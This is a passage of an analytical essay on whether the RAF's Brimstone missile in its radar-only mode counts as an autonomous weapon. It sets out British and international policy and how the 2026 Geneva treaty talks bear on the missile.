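The semi-autonomous category rests on the view that a homing missile carries out a decision a person has already made. Paul Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 directive, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz defended this view in an exchange with the physicist Mark Gubrud. Gubrud (2015) reports that they wanted to focus on the human's decision and avoid using the word "decision" for anything the weapon does, because it raises murky questions about machine intelligence and free will. They also noted that Germany had a torpedo in the Second World War that homed in on the noise of a ship's propellers. If that was an autonomous weapon, they argued, autonomous weapons are so old that the whole debate is unwarranted.

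There is a good case that when a commander uses Brimstone to attack tanks, the decision to attack is a human one. Nobody calls the RAF's old cluster bomb autonomous, because it doesn't select targets. A Brimstone sent to the same area can pass over cars. It would be odd to treat the commander's decision to attack the tanks there as less human because the weapon is more discriminating.

SIPRI makes a similar case about guided munitions in general. It left them out of its survey data, mainly because mapping them all would have required a separate study. It also thought their status as autonomous weapons was debatable, since people assign their targets in advance and the munitions use autonomy only to reach, follow and hit those targets.

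But SIPRI then names Brimstone as an exception, one of a small group of guided munitions with "some target selection autonomy", along with the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile and Norway's Naval Strike Missile and Joint Strike Missile. Because the crew assign Brimstone an area rather than a particular target, SIPRI compares it to a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. SIPRI found only four loitering munitions in service that could search and attack with no human help after launch, all of them Israeli. Brimstone differs from those mainly in having much less time to search, only a matter of seconds.

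Although SIPRI classifies Brimstone as a guided munition, its account supports Marsh's reading more than it opposes it. SIPRI goes further than Marsh in calling Brimstone the only guided munition then in operation with this ability. Marsh had already pointed to other missiles, and quoted MBDA's advertising for a version of its Exocet anti-ship missile whose radar can "discriminate and select targets at sea". If Brimstone is an autonomous weapon, some anti-ship missiles probably are too.

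Gubrud argues that the missile makes a decision as well as the operator. A missile approaching an unknown ship scores how well the radar and infrared signals match its database, and attacks if the score is high enough. The designers can set a high threshold, but if they required certainty, the missile would never hit anything. Each attack therefore depends on an uncertain judgement that no person makes at the time. The object that matches the database may not be the one the operator selected.

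Gubrud also argues that the semi-autonomous category has no clear edge, because an operator can select a target before the weapon starts looking for it. If a human only has to nominate the target, Gubrud writes, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous. The example at the time was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous even though it can steer around threats, search for an enemy fleet and pick one ship to attack while out of contact with any person. Gubrud counts any system operating without further human intervention as autonomous. If it does what its users intended, Gubrud argues, that shows only that it has not malfunctioned yet. By this rule, Brimstone is autonomous in both the desert and the valley. A treaty could then list the kinds of autonomous weapon that states may keep.

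The first of these arguments is hard to answer, because when a radar-only Brimstone mistakes a lorry for the fourth tank in a column, nobody in the aircraft has made that mistake. The second has lost some of its force since 2015. Gubrud complained that the directive did not make clear whether an operator could select a group of targets by type alone, and the 2023 glossary makes clear that this is not enough. Firing at tanks that someone has seen is different from firing at tanks that someone expects to be there, although the distinction is still unclear when the information is old or the search area is wide. A commander can apply this distinction, but an arms inspector cannot, because the evidence for it is what the crew knew when they fired.

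### Marsh's advice to the campaign

Marsh wrote for people who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had started in April 2013, and governments were to hold their first expert meeting on the subject in Geneva in May 2014. Marsh, who had worked on the arms trade at the Peace Research Institute Oslo since 2001, held that to get a humanitarian disarmament treaty, campaigners have to stigmatise the weapon by showing that it does unacceptable harm, and persuade governments that they can do without it. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions did both. The harm nuclear weapons do to civilians is well established, but the states that own them keep them because they still think they need them.

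Marsh argued that Brimstone and similar missiles cross the threshold set by Human Rights Watch, Sharkey and Heyns, and that this put the campaign for a ban in a difficult position. It is much harder to persuade governments that a weapon is not essential when they already have it than when nobody has built it, though Marsh did not think it impossible. Campaigners would have to explain why Britain did not need Brimstone or negotiate an exemption for it, and Marsh thought that creating such a loophole would be a difficult decision. Another risk was that some states might support a ban but set the threshold so high that the ban covered nothing they wanted to deploy, as the British definition would have done.

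The brief ends with the campaign's publicity problem. The campaign talked mostly about armed robots and drones, but Brimstone looks like an ordinary missile. Marsh expected real autonomous weapons to develop like household technology, where people once imagined robot servants but got machines that each do one job. The public would be hard to rouse against such a varied set of devices.

By Marsh's own two conditions, Brimstone is a poor target for a campaign. Nobody has reported a civilian death from the radar-only mode, so campaigners have little to stigmatise. Whether Britain needs that mode is less certain than the brief suggests. The RAF fought for years with the laser-guided version and is known to have used the radar-only mode against an enemy only once, so Britain could in principle give up the mode and keep the missile. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2014, because Russian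 armoured columns have since driven into Ukraine.

### Who cites Brimstone

Most people who bring Brimstone into this debate are researchers and journalists. Marsh and SIPRI discuss it at length, and Justin Bronk of RUSI described it to *The Telegraph* as close to fully autonomous. UST Media, a trade publisher, says the missile has "rudimentary autonomy", but that crews in Iraq and Syria could not use it because the rules of engagement required them to identify the target by sight and lock on before launch. This supports the inference that crews there relied on laser guidance.

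The best-known article on the subject is *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, a front-page New York Times story by John Markoff from November 2014. It covered moves towards autonomous warfare in the United States, Israel, Norway and Britain. SIPRI lists the article among its sources for treating Brimstone as a weapon that crews aim at an area. Gubrud cites the Pentagon's confirmation to Markoff that it regarded the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile as semi-autonomous.

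Like Bronk, SIPRI writes that missiles in a salvo can "coordinate with each other", citing Army Technology. This claim conflicts with the RAF's briefing and seems inconsistent with SIPRI's own chapter, which describes weapons that divide targets among themselves as a subject of research projects. The missiles probably do not communicate, at least in the original version. This affects how autonomous the salvo is, because the crew can know a fixed rule in advance but not how missiles would divide targets by communicating.

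Campaign groups have used Brimstone as an example less than one might expect. Donaldson and colleagues, writing for a member of the campaign, list existing weapons with autonomous elements. Their list includes Storm Shadow, another MBDA missile flown by the RAF, which looks for the particular target its planners have given it, but not Brimstone. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a paper for the campaign's research project, describes ten systems and also leaves Brimstone out. Several of the ten depend on a person to approve each attack. One is the Drone 40, a small flying grenade that can recognise the radar profile of a T-72 but, according to its maker's chief executive, will never attack without human confirmation, which radar-only Brimstone does not need. These are only two papers, and other groups in the campaign may have cited the missile elsewhere.

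Neither paper gives a reason for the omission. Kayser was interested in recent trends and mostly in uncrewed vehicles, which may be the whole explanation. But Brimstone also fits badly with the campaign's stated aim. Donaldson and colleagues write that the campaign's founders sought a "pre-emptive ban" on fully autonomous weapons, and a ban is not pre-emptive if the RAF has had such a weapon since 2005. This is less of a problem for Kayser, who accepts that weapons which detect targets by sensor and attack them "have been around for years", and looks for areas where regulation may be necessary. Kayser also uses "autonomous weapons" for weapons that apply force to targets their sensors detect, which clearly covers Brimstone in radar-only mode.

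## What human control over such a missile would require

In a 2011 doctrine note, where it reserved the word "autonomous" for machines able to understand their commander's intent, the Ministry of Defence wrote that a degree of autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" against "easily distinguished targets in low clutter environments". It said data from Brimstone and from ALARM, a missile that homed in on air-defence radars, would have "direct read-across" to such operations. But the ministry expected future drones to fly long missions over crowded cities and coasts, where it thought this data was unlikely to help much.

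In the note, the ministry also considered a drone that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. Letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", the ministry wrote, and would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the laws of war. Two of those laws are hard for a machine to apply. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at military targets, and proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. The ministry thought software would probably need some form of AI to apply them, and expected such AI in less than 15 years. That period ended in 2026. Nothing published suggests that Brimstone's software attempts either judgement, and the crew have to make both before launch.

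The British campaign group Article 36 replied in April 2013, in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. The group argued for meaningful human control, meaning that people must keep informed control over each attack. It accepted that armed forces already used weapons that fire when a sensor detects certain signs of a target, such as ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles. But it complained that the ministry had never explained how to limit both those signs and the setting in which the weapon searches for them so that together they guarantee meaningful control.

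An example shows why the two limits belong together. Suppose a seeker mistakes one in a hundred of the civilian vehicles it examines for a target, and examines all of them before it reaches a tank. The chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is about 5 per cent if there are five in the search area, and 26 per cent if there are 30. A seeker that errs once in a thousand could examine about 50 vehicles at the same 5 per cent risk. These error rates are invented, because nobody has published the real one, and the errors may not be independent. If one model of lorry has a radar signature like a tank's, the seeker may mistake every lorry of that model for a target. Still, a doctrine could set a tolerable risk, a tested error rate and a maximum amount of traffic, whereas the 2011 passage has only the phrases "easily distinguished" and "low clutter".

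### Information about the target area

Article 36 wants the people who plan and carry out an attack to have enough information about the target area, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects there. Brimstone meets the requirement on effects fairly well because it carries one small warhead and destroys itself if it finds no target. The crew's knowledge of the area depends on whether they have watched it themselves or are relying on someone else's report.

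The law of war already requires some of this control. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* explains that people planning an attack must do everything feasible to ensure that the targets are military. A crew that fired into a valley without looking at it through their targeting pod, when they could have, would probably struggle to show that they had done everything feasible.

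The group also wants the operator to know why any specific object has become a target. In radar-only mode the crew cannot know this, because the missile makes the match after they have fired. Read strictly, the requirement rules out every radar-only attack. A looser reading would allow an attack if the crew could work out the reason in advance from the matching rule and the vehicles they know are in the area. Crews were roughly in this position at Sebha in 2011, when NATO had already located the armour.

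### Understanding the target profile

Defenders of sensor-triggered weapons rely partly on the operator's understanding of how the sensor works, as Article 36 acknowledges. For Brimstone, the crew need to know what else the radar might mistake for a tank, and from which angles, not just that the missile searches for tanks. RAF instructors may well teach this, but nothing published shows whether the knowledge exists.

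A crew can also understand a profile perfectly and still be unable to use it. If the missile is set to attack pickups, the crew knows it will also accept a farmer's pickup as a target. Better training doesn't solve this problem, so the crew must either leave pickups out of the target library or fire only where no farmer could be.

### A positive act and someone to answer for it

Radar-only Brimstone clearly passes the test that a person must actively start the attack, because someone enters the settings and releases the missile. But the test excludes very little. Article 36 points out that nobody imagines a fully autonomous weapon operating without a human setting some of its parameters, and it regards those settings alone as insufficient. The test would start to matter if a drone could release Brimstones on its own, as the ministry's "small technical step" implies, though the RAF's Protector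 drone still has a crew.

Accountability is less clear. The commander who approves a radar-only attack and the crew who carry it out can answer for the place, the time and the size of the search area. If the missile then mistakes a lorry for a tank, they can answer for having accepted that risk, but they did not select the lorry as a target. The engineers set the matching threshold, and officials judged the missile fit for service. A military inquiry could trace these decisions, but the public could not, because the ministry keeps its legal reviews of new weapons and its rules of engagement secret. When an MP asked in 2012 whether the government would report to Parliament before deploying autonomous weapons, the government replied that it had none and did not commit to reporting.

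### Limits on place, time and number of targets

Brimstone's settings satisfy the limits on place and duration better than they satisfy the other tests. The crew set where the search starts and stops, and at 450 m/s a missile crosses a search area 2 km long in under five seconds. When a drone circles for hours, the situation on the ground has far more time to change.

The weak point in human control is the missile's flight to the search area. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. With the original missile, a crew who see a bus drive into the search area 20 seconds after launch cannot call off the attack. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, so this is no reason to single out Brimstone. But the crew do need a margin of empty ground around the search area, almost 900 m wide for a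 missile fired from 20 km away.

Article 36 allows a single attack to include several target objects. It considers control no longer meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need their own timely judgement of target, context and effects. The salvo at Sebha looks like one attack, because many missiles were sent to one military site at the same time. A dozen missiles searching separate patches along a valley are harder to classify, because one patch may hold only tanks while the next contains a village street. The group gives no distance or number at which one attack becomes several. In *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016), it asked the government to say what it takes "individual attack" to mean for autonomous weapons.

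### The comparison with cluster bombs

A defender of the radar-only mode can reply that these tests compare Brimstone with an ideal rather than with the BL755, the cluster bomb the RAF bought it to replace. Some of the BL755's 147 bomblets failed to explode and lay in the ground for years, and unlike Brimstone, none could reject a car as a target.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, the 2008 treaty under which Britain gave up cluster bombs, provides legal support for this reply. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than 4 kg, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The states that wrote the treaty evidently accepted that a weapon that finds its own target can do less harm than one that saturates an area.

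Used at the same place and time, Brimstone would almost certainly kill fewer bystanders than a BL755 cluster bomb. But a pilot flying low enough to drop a BL755 would usually have seen the vehicles, whereas Brimstone lets a crew attack ground they have never looked at. A more discriminating weapon can still do more harm if commanders use it in places where they would never have dropped a cluster bomb. Britain no longer has cluster bombs, and the obvious alternative now is the same missile with a person holding a laser spot on the target. The radar-only mode is better than laser guidance only when there are too many targets or nobody can get a laser on them.

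### British policy since 2013

On 26 March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Earlier that month he had written that no planned offensive system would be able to attack targets without a person in the command decision-making process. This statement did not cover Brimstone, which had already been in service for eight years, but the missile would have met the condition anyway because a commander decides to launch it. Also in March, the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt rejected a ban on weapons that select their own targets after activation, saying that existing law was sufficient.

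Three years later, Article 36 found that ministers had still not explained what human control consisted of, and urged them to do so with reference to weapons already in service, which would have included Brimstone. The group also reported that Britain appeared to be the only state to have explicitly ruled out new international law. Ministers preferred to rely on each country's legal reviews of its own new weapons.

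In 2022 the ministry's AI policy instead called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Involvement is weaker than control, because a person can be involved in an attack without being able to prevent any part of it. Forces News reported that when an MP asked the defence minister James Cartlidge in 2023 whether weapons should always be under direct human control, he answered with the 2022 phrase.

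A standard that changes with the setting has some merit. The RAF followed one in its use of Brimstone. The rules in Afghanistan required someone to monitor each attack until impact, while at Sebha commanders accepted settings made before launch. But the ministry's wording gives nobody outside the ministry a way to predict which attacks it allows. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, quoted by Computer Weekly, called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The criticism is fair for Brimstone, because officers could reasonably disagree about whether the policy permits a radar-only attack on an unseen column in a valley.

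A House of Lords committee examined AI in weapons in 2023. Professor Hugh Durrant-Whyte said in oral evidence that autonomy in weapons is to some extent a matter of degree. This description suits Brimstone, whose autonomy depends on the size of its search area. Professor Christian Enemark wrote in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that arguments between broad and narrow definitions had often held up the talks in Geneva, and Watts thought that states were unlikely ever to agree on a definition. The committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, nevertheless recommended that the government adopt one. The government declined in its response the following year.

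The British government told the United Nations in 2024 that it has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop any, according to a submission quoted in Charles Clover's *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* (Financial Times, 2026). The government defined such weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. Under this definition, Brimstone could count as fully autonomous only if the government conceded that the missile's crews were not involved enough, which would mean admitting that it had broken its own policy.

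Clover's article mainly covers an interview that Al Carns gave in Riga in late May 2026, when he was armed forces minister. Carns said that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. He said some British weapons already had significant autonomy, "where missile systems can fly forward and identify targets and strike them". He did not name a missile, but radar-only Brimstone closely fits the description. He insisted that his views were consistent with existing policy.

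It is unclear what Carns wanted to change. If launching a missile counts as being in the loop, Brimstone's crews are always in it, and removing them would mean letting a machine decide when to fire. If being in the loop means approving each target, the radar-only mode removed the human from it in 2005.

His remarks may not reflect the present government's view. Since he spoke, Andy Burnham has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and the Defence Secretary has changed twice (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). Spending plans suggest a move towards more autonomy. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) put planned spending on autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030 and call for mandatory testing and more transparency. For Brimstone, greater transparency could start with publishing how often the seeker accepts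 a civilian vehicle as a target.

The new government has been cautious about international rules. In a written answer of 20 October (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026), the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran listed a UN resolution, work within NATO and a series of meetings on responsible military AI, but did not mention a binding treaty.

### The treaty talks

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where every decision needs consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group adopted its text on 4 September 2026.

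The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari observes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" broadens the definition considerably. The definition would probably cover every Brimstone that has the radar-only mode, even when the crew use the laser. Under American policy, by contrast, whether the missile counts as autonomous depends on the attack. Britain might object that the crew intervene by entering the settings, but other states would be unlikely to accept a reading that excludes almost every weapon.

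Fitting the description does not make a weapon illegal. In a working paper on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) called the description "workable and principled" and backed the draft's prohibitions. Rules based on the description would most likely permit the radar-only mode within limits, because the ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons and states that have them had to agree to the final text. This is an inference, and it is unclear how tight the limits would be. In September 2025 delegates were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A treaty that relied on such a phrase would leave Brimstone's crews in about the same position as current British policy does.

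Campaigners thought the September text was good enough to start from, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues. By the middle of the CCW's review conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but they did not get a mandate to negotiate one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian, describes an all-night session that failed to overcome Russian objections and ended just before 5 am on 21 November. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. AFP's report, published in The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), is more hopeful. Both accounts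 are accurate, since the talks continue but any one of the convention's 128 parties can still block them. For now, the decision does not change the RAF's use of the radar-only mode.

The Red Cross's proposals would affect Brimstone more. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to prohibit the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the ban would cover weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. Brimstone targets vehicles, so the ban on targeting people would probably not apply, even though the missile kills the people inside. Whether its effects are predictable depends on the attack. A crew can predict the result well enough when firing at six tanks alone on a desert road, but not when relying on an old report about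 a busy valley.

The ICRC (2026) wants autonomous weapons used only against objects that are military by nature. That includes tanks but not ordinary pickups, which become military targets only through how people use them, so the RAF would have to remove pickups from the radar-only target library. Since 2021 the ICRC has also proposed limits on the area, duration and scale of use, suggested confining such weapons to places without civilians, and called for human supervision with a chance to intervene in time. The original missile's settings can limit area, duration and scale, and can confine an attack to a place without civilians if the target is in a desert or a tank park, but they cannot let the crew intervene after launch. A strict requirement for intervention would ban the radar-only mode on any missile that the crew cannot call off. Attacks like the one at Sebha could continue if states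 accepted a short flight and a small search area instead.

The campaign coalition now called Stop Killer Robots no longer seeks the pre-emptive ban its founders wanted. It wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the others. In March 2026 its delegate Lauren Barnard asked the expert group to make the measures in one part of the draft binding (Stop Killer Robots, *Box IV*, 2026). The coalition's rules would probably not ban Brimstone itself, but their effect on the radar-only mode would depend on how states defined meaningful control. If the operator had to know why each vehicle was a target, the mode would be illegal. If knowing the area and everything in it were enough, the rules would permit attacks on isolated, recently seen armour but forbid sending the missile to search a public road. The looser definition would also ease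 the difficulty Marsh foresaw, because Britain would lose only attacks that it has never publicly acknowledged making.
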